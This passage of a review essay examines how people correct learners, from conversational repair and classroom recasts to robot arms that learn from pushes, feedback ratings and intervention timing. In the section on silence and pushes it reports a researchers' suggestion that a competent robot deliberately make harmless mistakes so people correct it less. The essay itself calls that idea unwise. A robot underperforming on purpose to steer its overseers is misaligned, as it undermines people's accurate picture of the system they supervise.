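Leaving the other person to fix the problem works only if they respond. Goddard and Gillespie studied Reddit, where people don't have to reply. They collected 3,750 posts and their comments from 25 communities, and trained a classifier to find comments that started a repair. It found 26,249, and 45% of these had no reply.

Goddard and Gillespie attribute this mainly to short threads, which average 3.6 turns, so many repairs start in the last comment. Readers may also find the answer elsewhere in the discussion. It is hard to say how many repairs really fail. In the hand-coded comments, the original writer completed 187 repairs, someone else completed 102, and only 66, about 19%, remained incomplete. The definition of a repair is also broad. One of their examples, "But why can't you?", could be an ordinary follow-up question.

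Only eight of the hand-coded repairs were open requests. This fits the finding about noise, since people can't mishear a written comment. But writing online also changes how repairs end, because a stranger can leave without answering. A robot arm that doesn't understand speech is an even less reliable partner, so it is reasonable for people to fix its mistakes themselves.

### "I don't mean X, I mean Y"

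The repairs described so far deal with something one person said or failed to hear. In third-position repair, the speaker discovers from the listener's response that the listener misunderstood.

One of Schegloff's examples comes from a civil defence headquarters. Annie, the press officer, asks the chief engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. Annie tells him she doesn't mean the shelters, she means the roads. "Oh!" he says, and a few seconds later he starts again with the roads.

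These repairs tend to have the same parts in the same order. They usually open with "no", though Annie's didn't. The speaker may then reject the listener's interpretation ("I don't mean X") before giving the intended one ("I mean Y"). If the listener has mistaken a remark for a complaint and apologized or made an excuse, the speaker usually accepts this before correcting the misunderstanding, as in "No, that's okay". Speakers sometimes stop halfway through "I mean" to add a part they skipped, which suggests the order matters to them.

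Schegloff points out that speakers are repairing their own earlier words, even though the opening "no" sounds like disagreement. Annie is repairing her question so that the engineer can answer it again, not saying that he was wrong about the shelters.

A learner should respond to this differently than to a criticism of its work. The engineer needs to change his understanding of the request and then answer the new one, but he has no reason to change his view of shelters or how he reports on them. A robot that used the reward reading might infer that Annie dislikes hearing about shelters, and leave them out the next time she wanted to know about them. The local reading would also be misleading, because the engineer gave a good answer to the question he thought he had heard.

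The mental-model reading is closest, but it deals with people who misjudge the learner, and here the learner has misjudged the person. A robot that tracks expectations needs to account for both possibilities.

Listeners can also catch their own misunderstandings. A visiting researcher asks a receptionist whether she has a calendar, and she reaches for the one on her desk. He asks if she has one that hangs on the wall. "Oh, you want one," she says, realizing that he wants a calendar to keep, not just look at. Schegloff calls this fourth-position repair. He bases his account on only a handful of cases, since most problems come to light earlier. To do the same, a learner would need to remember how it had interpreted an instruction and reconsider that interpretation when the person's next move didn't fit.

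### Misunderstandings that survive

Third-position repair depends on the speaker seeing how the listener has misunderstood them. People are surprisingly good at this, but Schegloff includes a conversation in which neither side did it. In the late 1960s, a man called a radio show to talk about withdrawal from Vietnam. The host compared it with Korea, and they both started saying "there". The caller said American troops were there under the United Nations. The host called this cockeyed and told him several times to check his facts. By the end of the call they were nearly shouting.

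The caller did check, and rang back later in the programme with a page reference from the *World Almanac*. It then emerged that he had been talking about Korea and the host about Vietnam. The host apologized.

The host's corrections addressed a claim the caller had never made. They were emphatic, easy to understand, and worded like ordinary disagreement. A listener who judged them by their form would have accepted them as corrections of fact. The caller and the host cleared up the misunderstanding only because the programme put them back in touch.

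People also leave errors alone when they could correct them. In *Preliminary notes on abdicated other-correction*, Jefferson (2007) describes a telephone call in which Claire tells Sara that Sara's own class is on Tuesdays, Wednesdays and Friday. Sara says "Mm hm". Claire corrects herself to Thursday, and Sara says "Mm hm" again in the same way. Jefferson first thought Sara couldn't have noticed the mistake, and only later realized that the mistake was about Sara's own timetable.

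Jefferson suggests that people who have to explain why they didn't correct an error typically say "I knew what you meant". She offers only a remembered example, and her collection of errors that listeners recognized but let pass is small. Still, a few clear cases are enough to show that silence doesn't always mean the listener found nothing wrong, which is a problem for any robot that treats silence as approval. Schegloff likewise notes that people sometimes let it go when they realize someone has misunderstood them.

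Silence is difficult to interpret even with a full transcript. Jefferson was in the car when her grandmother complained that Jefferson's mother, who was driving, hadn't been going to stop at "that green light". After a pause, her grandmother said, "I mean red light." Jefferson's mother, a former nursery-school teacher, replied, "Red light. That's right." Her reply makes the pause look like a patient wait for the grandmother to find her own mistake, but Jefferson adds that her mother may just as well have been silently fuming about the criticism of her driving.

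### People who are still learning

Schegloff and colleagues end their paper with a possible exception to the rule that people avoid correcting others outright. Parents seem to correct children more freely, and people may do the same with anyone who isn't yet competent at something, whatever their age. Schegloff and colleagues suggest that this lasts only until the learner can notice and fix their own mistakes, but they caution that the idea rests on passing observation and a limited amount of recorded material. If they are right, the exception matters a lot for robots, which are learners almost by definition.

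In *The Organization of Repair in Classroom Talk* (1990), McHoul analysed recordings of school lessons and found that teachers often started repairs of their pupils' answers. However, they usually held back the right answer and gave clues or asked the question again until a pupil found it. Teachers step in more than friends would, but they still tend to let the learner make the correction. Someone who pushes a robot arm to exactly the right height corrects it more directly than most teachers correct a pupil.

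Teachers of foreign languages often use a gentler method, the recast, in which they repeat what the learner said without the error. If a pupil says "He goed home", the teacher might answer, "Yes, he went home." A recast is close to an embedded correction and has the same weakness, which is that the pupil may not know whether the teacher is correcting the verb or just agreeing.

Lyster and Ranta (1997), in *Corrective Feedback and Learner Uptake*, studied four French immersion classes in Canada, where English-speaking children took lessons in French. Recasts made up 55% of the teachers' corrections, but pupils reacted to only 31% of those recasts in their next turn. When teachers instead prompted pupils to produce the right form themselves, the pupils reacted every time.

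This result shows that a teacher can't rely on a pupil's immediate reaction to find out whether a recast has worked. It doesn't prove that pupils learned less from recasts. A prompt requires an answer, while a teacher who has just given a recast may carry on talking and leave the pupil no room to reply. A pupil could also notice the right form, say nothing, and use it the following week.

Young children may get more from these replies than the classroom figures suggest. Chouinard and Clark (2003), in *Adult Reformulations of Child Errors as Negative Evidence*, studied recordings of five children learning English or French as a first language. Parents often rephrased their children's mistakes, and the children often repeated the new form or acknowledged it. When a parent had misunderstood, a child could reject the new version. Chouinard and Clark argue that if an adult expresses the same meaning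 in a different way, the child can infer that their own way was wrong. That inference works only if the child believes that both versions mean the same thing.

### What a push leaves out

Most repair in conversation is local. People deal with something one of them just said, then return to what they were talking about. This is weak evidence for reading a correction as local when it has no marker of wider scope, because the recordings rarely follow people long enough to show what they do with a correction later. And if people treat a robot more like a pupil than a friend, they may intend more of their corrections as general lessons.

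A push has no equivalent of "not X, Y". It also has no obvious equivalent of "You mean...?", but a robot could create one by starting to move lower and waiting to see whether the person stops it.

Third-position repair is harder to replace with a push. Suppose a person pushes the mug down, and the robot responds by lowering it and tilting it. If the person said, "No, I mean lower, not tilted," the robot could reinterpret the first push. If the person instead pushes again, that might mean the same thing, or it might mean that the mug is still too high. In either case, the basic update rule would leave the robot's interpretation of the first push unchanged.

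## User studies: robots that learn from being pushed

To test whether robots can learn from pushes, researchers asked people to stand next to real robot arms and push them. In most of these experiments, the researchers decide what the robot should do, such as carry a cup close to the table, and give the robot a reward function with at least one wrong weight. They show participants the desired motion, and often the robot's original plan too. Participants then push the arm during the task to correct it, and the researchers compare robots that interpret pushes differently.

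Losey and colleagues point out that participants might each have their own preferences, which nobody can observe directly. The researchers therefore choose the target themselves, so that they can calculate how far the robot's final weights are from the right ones.

### Learning compared with giving way

In the first study, ten people from the University of California, Berkeley, worked with a seven-jointed arm that carried a cup. All ten had technical backgrounds, but none had used this robot before. In one task the arm tilted the cup, in another it carried the cup too high, and in the third it passed over a laptop. Each person did every task twice with each of two robots. One robot updated its weights after a push and replanned the rest of the task. The other gave way like a spring, then returned to its original path when the person let go, which is how robots most commonly respond to physical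 contact.

People used less force on the learning robot and spent less of the 15-second task pushing it. The task cost was also lower, meaning that the cup's tilt, height or distance from the laptop stayed closer to the target. All three differences were highly significant (p < 0.0001). Participants also felt that the learning robot took less effort to work with, and they rated it as follows:

| Rating out of 7 (higher is better) | Robot that gives way | Robot that learns |
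|---|---|---|
| It understood what the person wanted | 1.70 | 5.10 |
| It worked with the person | 1.80 | 4.80 |
| Its response to pushes was easy to anticipate | 4.90 | 4.70 |
| Its response to pushes was not surprising | 3.10 | 3.70 |

The differences in understanding and collaboration were significant, but those in the two measures of predictability were not. One participant could tell that the learning robot had changed but not what it had learned, commenting that a hard enough push sometimes made it "fall into another mode".

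Ten people are too few to show that the two robots were equally predictable, but the result fits a general difficulty with learning during a task. Each push changes the plan, and the person sees the new plan only as the arm carries it out. The robot that gives way is easier to get used to because it always returns to the same path. People did marginally better with it on their second attempt, but not with the learning robot.

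### Bending the path or learning from the bend

The robot that gives way doesn't learn anything, so this study can't show whether the reward reading is better than the local reading. Losey and colleagues compared the two readings only in simulation, where a robot carried coffee across a flat world and a simulated person wanted it to keep away from a laptop. Whenever the robot strayed too far from the person's preferred path, the person guided it back.

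Two robots bent their planned paths in the same way after each push. One adopted the bent path as its new plan, while the other used it to update its weight for the laptop and then replanned the whole route. After four corrections, the learning robot followed the preferred path on its own. The other robot needed more corrections and more effort from the person, because each push changed only part of the path and the person had to build the right path piece by piece.

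The conditions suited the learning robot because the simulated person had one lasting preference and the robot already had a feature for it. If the person had instead been steering the robot around a wet patch that it had no feature for, the learning robot might have attributed the push to the laptop and planned a detour in the wrong place. Bending the path would still have taken the robot around at least part of the patch.

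### One feature or all of them

In Losey and colleagues' simulation of a person who kept pulling the cup towards their own body, updating one feature at a time reduced the number of corrections because the person had less to undo. The robot that updated every feature learned early on to carry the cup near the person, who then spent the second half of the task correcting this. Updating one feature at a time made no difference when the simulated person pushed accurately, so its benefit depends on what mistakes real people make, which a simulation can't establish.

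The second user study tested this with 12 people, 11 of whom had technical backgrounds. The robot had features for the length of its path, the cup's height above the table and the cup's angle. In one task it carried the cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. Participants knew which learning rule the robot was using and how the rule worked, but they could push however they liked.

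| | Only the height weight was wrong | The height and angle weights were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match between final and correct weights | No significant difference | Better with one feature at a time |
| Final error in cup angle | Smaller with one feature at a time | Smaller with one feature at a time |
| Final error in height | Smaller with all features at once | Smaller with one feature at a time |
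| Updates in the wrong direction | Fewer with one feature at a time | Fewer with one feature at a time |

The one-feature rule was clearly better when two weights were wrong. When only the height weight was wrong, the rule protected the angle weight, which was already right, but the robot learned the height less well (p < 0.001). This may be because some pushes tilted the cup more than they lowered it, so the rule selected the wrong feature. Losey and colleagues suggest that the rule becomes more useful as the teaching task gets more complex.

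Participants thought the one-feature robot was better at updating what they had meant to change (p = 0.031). They also reported less need to undo things it had learned by mistake, for example by re-teaching something it knew at the start (p < 0.01). They did not report significantly more success in teaching it or find its mistakes significantly easier to undo. Since they knew which rule they were working with, their expectations may have influenced these answers. But the robot's record of updates in the wrong direction supports what they said about mistakes.

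The two rules didn't differ significantly in how long or how hard people pushed, and the quality of the path the arm followed didn't differ overall. Better weights would mainly help on the next task, which the study didn't include.

### Pushes in sequence

Li and colleagues tested whether robots learn more from a series of pushes when they interpret the pushes together. In an online experiment, 15 people used the arrow keys to correct simulated robots. In a separate experiment with real robots, nine people pushed two arms that were carrying a bag of groceries between them. Participants could correct only one robot at a time. Li and colleagues compared inferring the reward function from each correction separately, from the final path alone, and from the whole sequence.

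With only one simulated robot, the final path was about as informative as the whole sequence, because people could correct the robot almost perfectly. With two robots that had to stay in formation, the final path was much less informative, no matter how well people corrected them.

The real arms started moving towards the wrong side of the table, and their initial reward function didn't account for the fact that the bag was full and shouldn't be squeezed or stretched. With three candidate reward functions, a random guess would have been right a third of the time.

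| What the robot learned from | Correct reward function identified |
|---|---|
| The whole sequence of pushes | 82% |
| The final path | 53% |
| Each push separately | 31% |

These percentages are rough because they come from nine people with five runs each. Still, a robot that considered each push separately did no better than chance. More pushes could even make it worse, because the correct reward function sometimes looked likely at first and then less likely than others after further pushes. As in Li and colleagues' original example, the first push squeezed or stretched the bag, which misled a robot that didn't connect it with the second.

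This is strong evidence against treating related pushes as independent, but weaker evidence that the sequence method would work in a kitchen, where nobody gives the robot a list of three possibilities that includes the right one.

### What the researchers decided in advance

These experiments show that brief, imprecise pushes from people who had never used the robot can correct a wrong weight during a task, even though the learning rules make many approximations. But they don't show that a push should be interpreted as evidence about the reward, because the researchers designed the experiments so that this interpretation was correct.

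| What a robot at home would have to work out | What the researchers had already decided |
|---|---|
| Are my weights wrong? | Yes, in every task |
| Did the person misjudge my plan? | Unlikely at the start of Losey and colleagues' tasks, since participants had just seen the plan |
| Does the correction apply only to this moment? | No, the target covered the whole path |
| Do I have a feature for what the person cares about? | Yes, and there were only two to four features in total |
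| Is the person trying to save effort? | Yes, they had instructions to do so |

The learning rules assume that people weigh a better result against the effort of pushing. In both papers, the researchers told participants to get the right behaviour with as little correction as possible, so participants had been instructed to act as the rules assume. Without that instruction, people at home might push a robot out of curiosity, or put up with a bad path because they don't want to get up.

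The researchers also told participants what behavior to aim for, so a participant who didn't mind how high the robot carried a cup would still have pushed it down. The robot learned what the researchers had asked for, which may not have been what the participant wanted.

Suppose that, in real use, a third of pushes came from people who had misjudged a good plan. A robot that always treated a push as information about its reward weights would then adjust good weights a third of the time. The experiments would not have revealed this, because they never included a robot whose weights were already right.

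This objection applies most to the comparison between learning and giving way. The robot that gave way was bound to do badly because it had a wrong plan that it couldn't change. The objection matters less when all the robots use the reward reading, as in the comparison of one-feature and all-feature learning, or in Li and colleagues' experiments. In those studies, the assigned target gives no method an obvious advantage, and it lets researchers measure which method recovers the weights more accurately.

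Of the 22 people in Losey and colleagues' two studies, 21 had technical backgrounds, and all came from one university community. The main differences were large enough to show up in small samples, but people with less technical experience may push in different ways. The researchers also deliberately chose features that were easy to understand. They acknowledge that robots in practice will need more features, some of them unintuitive.

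### How far newer studies have fixed this

Wang and colleagues used a larger sample and a robot that was sometimes right. Each of 120 people from a university community supervised an arm through 64 attempts to put a block into a hole of the matching colour. The arm sometimes headed for the right place, sometimes slightly missed, and sometimes went to the wrong colour. Participants decided whether to step in, so they could correct the arm when it didn't need it. The group's earlier analysis, *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, found some unnecessary corrections.

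To make the outcome matter to participants, the researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that a bonus depended on its success. The robot actually followed preset paths and everyone received the full bonus, as the researchers explained afterwards. The study therefore shows when people choose to correct a robot, but not whether their corrections would have taught it anything. The block's colour determined where it belonged, so participants still had no say in the goal.

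The same is true of the 876 corrections that Wang and Fitzgerald reanalysed. They say they can't compare their estimates of people's values with the real ones, so they tested the estimates on goals and timing instead. Their combined model did about as well on people it hadn't trained on, so it probably wasn't just learning a few participants' habits. But they haven't yet used the estimates to control a robot.

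Other recent studies still assign participants a target. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people typed corrections for a simulated arm while looking at its current path and the path it was supposed to follow. Five of them had little or no experience with robots, an improvement on the earlier samples. The researchers also changed the objects on the table between corrections, so a robot that had learned to avoid a laptop might next have to avoid a phone. This tests scope better than one cup on one path, although the researchers had decided in advance that the preference covered all electronic devices. *CRED* (2026) asked people to compare pairs of robot paths, and its instructions also defined a correct reward function.

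Assigning participants a target is reasonable and can reveal something about how people teach. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) told 12 people to keep a mug upright, close to the table, away from a laptop and away from people, and repeated these four objectives before each part of the study. Participants then gave a real robot arm extra demonstrations to make up for an initial set that didn't cover one objective well enough.

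| What the robot did before asking for demonstrations | Average change in the quality of the learned reward |
|---|---|
| Gave no explanation | −0.018 |
| Showed what it had learned so far | −0.016 |
| Named the feature it was unsure about | +0.021 |

On this measure, 1 is the difference between the best and worst available paths, so the changes are small. When the robot named a feature, the learning method also gave that feature more weight in the new demonstrations, which contributed to the gain. Even so, the results suggest that knowing all four objectives wasn't enough for people to express them all clearly in their movements. If that is also true of pushes, a robot shouldn't assume that someone is indifferent to a feature just because they didn't correct it.

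Studies can also let people choose what they want. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designed four kinds of signal for a robot that helped them find items while they were busy with something else. There was no correct design, and all 25 created signals they liked. An experiment on pushing could work similarly, although these participants weren't correcting the robot's movements. Ngui and colleagues plan to study how people choose between moving the robot and moving the objects around it, which would let people choose at least the form of the correction.

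An experiment to find out what people mean by a push would need to go further. It could ask people beforehand how they like their cups carried, and give some of them a robot that already carries them that way. After a push, the robot could show its original plan and ask whether the person still wanted to change it. The robot could then move to a second table and let the person choose between the original height and the corrected one. Someone who still wanted the change at the first table but chose the original height at the second would have meant the push to apply only to the first table.

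## Experiments that vary the learner: when and why people step in

Researchers can test whether people's corrections depend only on the task by keeping the task the same and changing how good the learner is, how clearly it moves, or how much of its knowledge and plans it shows people. If only the task mattered, people would respond to a given movement in the same way whichever robot made it.

### The same step, praised or scolded

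In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without touching any green squares. After each step, participants rated it on a slider from −50 to 50, labeled with punishments such as scolding at one end and rewards such as treats at the other.

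The researchers told participants that their dog was already bad, alright or good at the task, and used the first two rounds to show this. The bad dog walked straight through the green squares, the alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and the good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the longer route. All participants therefore rated the same first step, but it was an improvement for the bad dog and a decline for the good one.

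| How the dog had behaved before | Mean rating of the step | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

The ratings for the bad dog were significantly higher than those for the other two, which did not differ significantly from each other. MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback works like an advantage, a standard quantity in reinforcement learning:

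advantage = value of the action − value of behaving as usual

Suppose crossing the green squares is worth 0, the longer route 6 and the shortest route 10. The longer route then has an advantage of 6 for a dog that always crosses the green, 0 for a dog that always takes the longer route, and −4 for a dog that always takes the shortest. The signs match the ratings of the bad and good dogs. But the alright dog should have been rated about zero, yet its mean rating was the lowest of the three. Perhaps participants were annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of feedback. The experiment can't rule this out, because the dog's usual behaviour and its apparent response to feedback varied together.

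A learner that ignores its own history can learn the wrong behavior from such ratings. TAMER, an older method, treats each rating as a sample of a fixed score for the action. MacGlashan and colleagues used it to train a small wheeled robot. They first rewarded the robot many times in quick succession for staying still near a ball, then taught it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they put out both objects, the robot correctly stayed still, so they gave it one reward. That was less than the earlier burst, so TAMER lowered its score for staying still, and the robot drove forward.

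People tend to praise a learner less as it improves, so this could happen often. In the researchers' own method, COACH, any reward makes the rewarded action more likely. COACH learned five behaviours on the same robot in under two minutes each, but the trainer was one of the researchers and knew which teaching strategies COACH could use.

Reading feedback as a comment on an action also keeps a learner from repeating steps just to collect points. Suppose a trainer gives the dog 2 points for each step towards the goal and −1 for each step back. If the dog tries to collect as many points as possible, it will walk back and forth forever, gaining a point each round trip, but if it takes the points to mean "right" and "wrong", it will go to the goal.

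*Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) used a virtual animal-training task to test whether people expect a learner to treat rewards and punishments as reinforcement or as communication. People rated isolated actions in one experiment and a learner over time in the other. Both results better fitted a learner that treats feedback as communication. *People teach with rewards and punishments as communication, not reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) develops the same contrast.

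None of these people took control, so their ratings aren't quite corrections. Still, the dog experiment suggests that people may be stricter with a learner they have seen do better.

### A weak robot and a strong one

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* tested this with the arm that placed coloured blocks in matching holes. Sixty people supervised it for 64 attempts each. Half worked with a weak robot, which would have succeeded in 25% of attempts without help, and half with a strong one, which would have succeeded in 75%. Half of the planned failures were attempts at a hole of the wrong colour, and the rest were misses.

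The researchers also varied how the arm moved, with ten people in each of the six combinations. Predictable motion was short and efficient. Legible motion exaggerated the arm's direction so people could guess the target early, while illegible motion started towards the wrong targets.

They expected people to trust the strong robot. People would then correct it later, miss more of its failures and make fewer unneeded corrections than with the weak robot. The reported results were the reverse:

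| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, legible motion | 4% | 16% |
| Path remaining at the first correction, predictable motion | 5% | 14% |

(In this table and below, "failure" and "success" refer to what the robot would have done without help.)

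The researchers' explanation is that people expect a lot from a strong robot and step in at the first sign of trouble, but let a weak robot continue until it is clearly about to fail. This fits the dog experiment, but fits less well with the table-clearing study by Chen and colleagues, where people stepped in less once they had seen the robot succeed. The two tasks differ, though, in that a misplaced block is much less serious than a broken wine glass. Fatigue could also play a part, since someone who has to correct about three in four attempts for an hour may get slower at it.

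Legible motion made no significant difference to how many failures people missed or how many successes they corrected. Most people waited to step in until the arm was close to its target, when the target was clear even if the motion was illegible. Legible motion may therefore have had little chance to stop people from stepping in because they had misjudged where the arm was going. Ten people per combination is also too few to detect a modest effect.

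The study also tested the common assumption that people can make a correction more precise by putting in more effort. The correlation between effort and precision was positive in all six combinations, but it ranged from only 0.01 to 0.18. Even at 0.18, differences in effort account for only about 3% of the differences in precision when both are ranked. The researchers count this as support for the assumption, but a robot could learn very little about a push's precision from its force.

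### What silence and a push are worth

A robot can't observe whether a correction was needed. It sees only that someone pushed it or didn't, and has to work out how likely it was to have been failing. That depends on how often it fails as well as on how people behave. Applying the study's rates to 1,000 attempts by each robot gives:

| Out of 1,000 attempts | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
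| Failures that people corrected | 665 | 243 |
| Failures that people missed | 85 | 7 |
| Successes that people corrected anyway | 5 | 74 |
| Successes that people left alone | 245 | 676 |
| Share of uncorrected attempts that hid a failure | 26% | 1% |
| Share of corrections that nobody needed to make | Under 1% | 23% |

Based on these figures, the weak robot should treat nearly every push as a sign of a real mistake, but should not assume that a person who doesn't push approves. The strong robot can make that assumption, but it should treat pushes with caution because almost a quarter of them come when nothing is wrong.

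The study itself gives very different figures for silence. It defines the false omission rate as the share of uncorrected attempts that were intended failures, which is the same quantity as the 26% and 1% above. But it reports 4.1% for the weak robot and 7.1% for the strong one. Averaging over participants instead of attempts can't explain the difference. If people missed 11.3% of the weak robot's failures, the average false omission rate for that robot must be at least 8.5%, however unevenly the misses were spread. (The minimum would occur if a few people missed every failure and everyone else missed none.)

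The two robots' labels may have been swapped in this part of the analysis. With the error rates swapped, the calculation gives a false omission rate of about 4% for the strong robot and 9% for the weak one, roughly the reverse of the published rates. If the labels were swapped, the surprising result would disappear, and people would have missed more of the strong robot's failures, as the researchers had predicted.

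The study's correction counts don't settle whether the published or the exchanged rates are right. The study lists 1,411 corrections of the weak robot. The published rates imply about 1,290 and the exchanged rates about 1,450, so the exchanged rates fit better. For the strong robot it lists 539 corrections, which isn't close to either the roughly 610 implied by the published rates or the roughly 455 implied by the exchanged ones.

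The practical conclusion is better supported than the psychological one. If the rates were swapped between the two robots, silence would still hide more failures with the weak robot (9% against 4%), and corrections would still be less reliable with the strong one (6% unneeded, against 3%). This is mostly because people have more failures to miss with a weak robot and more successes to interrupt with a strong one.

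The researchers draw the opposite conclusion, advising against relying on silence with a highly competent robot. This follows from their 4.1% and 7.1% rates but not from their other rates. They also suggest that a competent robot might make occasional harmless mistakes on purpose, so that people expect less of it and correct it less. It would be unwise to build that into a robot before someone resolves the discrepancy.

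The paper argues more convincingly that a missed correction usually does more damage than an unneeded one. If someone takes over when the robot was already moving a block to the right hole, they will probably still put it there, so the robot learns nothing false about the goal. If they ignore a failure, the robot may learn to repeat it. But this holds only for a robot that learns from where the person puts the block. A robot trained with a method such as RLIF, which penalizes the actions just before any intervention, would learn from an unneeded correction that a good approach was bad.

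### How late people step in

Two later analyses by the same group, both from 2026, cover the timing of corrections. They use data from 120 people, which the group credits to the 60-person study, so the analyses aren't independent evidence.

People in this larger data set usually corrected the robot late. Only 876 of the 3,585 corrections came in the first 90% of its path, and the rest, about three quarters, came in the last tenth. People may have waited simply because many of the arm's errors were near misses that became obvious only at the end. People often delay corrections in conversation too, but there they do it to give the speaker a chance to fix the mistake.

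Wang and colleagues tested which features of the arm's motion mattered to their timing model by removing one at a time and measuring how much worse the predictions became. They did this separately for corrections in the first 70%, 80% and 90% of the path, and then for all corrections.

| Feature removed | Effect on the model's predictions |
|---|---|
| Efficiency of the path | Worse for the first 80%, the first 90% and all corrections |
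| Whether the arm was moving straight towards the goal | Worse for the first 80% and 90% |
| Whether the arm was moving in the direction a smooth controller would choose | Worse for the first 80% |
| Whether the arm kept moving in the same direction | Worse only when all corrections were included |
| Distance to the goal | Better for the first 70%, 80% and 90% |

No single feature was essential. Wang and colleagues take the last row to mean that people attend more to how the arm is moving than to how far it has to go. That result may have more to do with the model than with people, because a feature can be useful to a person and still lead a small model to learn patterns that don't hold up on new data. But the full model did better than one that used efficiency alone, which is evidence against the common assumption that people step in simply because a path is inefficient.

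The full model also used the arm's whole path so far. A robot that uses only its current position may therefore misinterpret why someone stepped in, because the person may be responding to ten seconds of odd behaviour that has just ended.

### Before the push and after it

Wang and Fitzgerald used the 876 earlier corrections to try two versions of each of their comparisons. For the period after the push, they compared the corrected path with the planned one either as a whole or moment by moment. For the period before it, they assumed that the robot's behaviour looked either steadily worse until the person stepped in, or steadily better up to some peak and then worse.

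They trained a neural network on each version to score the robot's behaviour, then tested the scores on two tasks:

| What the network learned from | Error in inferring the goal (0 is perfect) | Error in predicting the time left before the correction |
|---|---|---|
| After the push: whole paths | 0.70 | 1.12 seconds |
| After the push: moment by moment | 0.07 | 1.18 seconds |
| Before the push: steady decline | 0.16 | 0.94 seconds |
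| Before the push: rise, then decline | 0.24 | 1.11 seconds |

These figures come from the runs that Wang and Fitzgerald used to choose their settings, but the methods ranked in much the same order in the final evaluation. Each kind of comparison did best on one task, but the steady-decline model was also fairly good at inferring the goal. This makes sense if a robot heading for the wrong hole looks worse the closer it gets.

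The order of events before a correction also helped predict when it would come. When Wang and Fitzgerald shuffled the scores leading up to each correction, five of the six models in the final comparison predicted its timing less well. The exception was the model that learned moment by moment from the corrected path, which did not use the order of events before the correction.

They also compared the neural networks with a simple weighted sum of the same features, the form that most of the reward models use. With the moment-by-moment comparisons, the error in inferring the goal was 0.07 for the networks and 1.57 for the weighted sum. This suggests that a person's opinion of a robot's motion isn't a simple total of its good and bad points. It doesn't show that weighted sums are wrong for preferences such as keeping a mug upright, because the features described only motion, such as direction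 and progress.

A robot couldn't use either result directly yet. The networks were trained with the correct goals as targets, which a robot at home wouldn't have. The timing test also gave the model the correct goal, and it included only attempts that someone had corrected. It shows that the model can estimate when a correction will come if one is coming, but a robot would first need to know whether to expect one.

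Wang and Fitzgerald also tested a version of MILE, the model in which people compare what they would do with what they expect the robot to do. Their combined model, which used both sides of the intervention, did significantly better than this version on both tasks. However, Wang and Fitzgerald had to rebuild MILE to score behaviour instead of choosing actions, so the result doesn't show whether its account of people is right.

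### A learner that reports what it doesn't know

A teacher's expectations are easier to study when the learner tries to change them, as Callaghan and colleagues' card-sorting learner did. Teachers gave it examples rather than corrections, but having a wrong idea of what the learner knows causes the same difficulty in both cases.

In one version of the task, red cards go in the first bin, blue cards go in the second, and green cards can go in either. The cards also differ in shape, number and fill. A teacher thinking of the colour rule will tend to keep sorting red and blue cards, because those are the colours in the rule. The learner may still suspect that the rule is about shape, and the teacher may not realize that another red card won't help.

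All the learners in the study could report what they were unsure about. When the learner that modelled its teacher detected a misunderstanding, it added a second sentence that acknowledged what the teacher seemed to be trying to teach and named another possibility it hadn't yet ruled out. For a fair comparison, the two simpler learners also sometimes gave two sentences, either when the learner that modelled its teacher would have done so or at random, but both sentences were about their own uncertainty.

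After two-sentence messages, people chose significantly more informative cards for the learner that modelled its teacher than for either of the others. After one-sentence messages, the learner with random timing did significantly worse than both of the others. Both the content of the second sentence and good timing therefore seem to have helped.

The effect on teaching as a whole was smaller. People showed a slight tendency to finish with fewer cards, but there was no clear difference in how many they used after the learner already knew the rule. They rated the feedback as more useful (3.62, against 3.14 for both simpler learners) but were no more confident that the learner had understood. Many couldn't tell the learners apart.

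Callaghan and colleagues suggest that people taught better without noticing. If this carries over to robots, asking people whether they felt understood would be the wrong way to judge such messages. The messages may also help more when the task is harder, since most participants in this study found a workable strategy whichever learner they had.

### Showing the robot's next move

A robot can also show people what it is about to do. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PHIL, a system that displays the planned path of a robot's gripper in a headset, as a trail of coloured points in the real workspace. The trail covers the next 1.5 seconds and refreshes every half second. If the operator doesn't like the planned path, they squeeze a trigger and steer the arm with a hand controller.

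The robot keeps planning while the person is in control, and the headset shows what it would do if they let go. PHIL treats each of these plans as rejected while the person keeps control, and the latest plan as accepted when they release the trigger. This makes the absence of a correction more informative than usual, because the person has just seen what they are allowing.

PHIL then trains the robot to prefer what the person did to the plan they rejected. With five runs' worth of corrections, average success on four household tasks was 70.3%, against 44.0% for HG-DAgger, which copies corrections that people made without a preview. But these two methods differ in both the preview and the training. Jiang and colleagues also tested each separately, with robots that had very few original demonstrations. Averaging their four tasks gives:

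| How the robot learned | Corrections without a preview | Corrections with a preview | A mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| By copying the corrections | 37% | 40% | 52% |
| By preferring the corrections to the rejected plans | 31% | 54% | 12% |

Without any corrections, the average was 16%. The preview made little difference to a robot that copied, but a large one to a robot that compared the correction with the rejected plan. This is consistent with the preview mainly clarifying what people are rejecting. Without a preview, an operator rejects what the robot has just done or seems about to do, so the system may record a plan as rejected that the operator would have accepted.

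The results for the mixture are harder to explain. The robot did best with it when learning by copying, but worst when learning by comparing, where it did slightly worse than with no corrections. Each figure averages only four sets of 25 trials, and each mixture contained five runs. Still, a robot that learns by comparison may need data on whether the person could see its plan when they stepped in.

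The preview also changed what the corrections contained. Without it, people often stepped in after an error had begun, so the data included a lot of backing away and trying again. Robots that copied these corrections sometimes backed away when nothing was wrong. Jiang and colleagues counted 214 such unnecessary recoveries in 120 successful runs, compared with 21 in 120 runs by robots that had copied corrections made with a preview. Corrections made up a similar share of the training data, averaging about 20% without the preview and 19% with it, but with the preview people spent more of their correcting showing the robot how to do the task.

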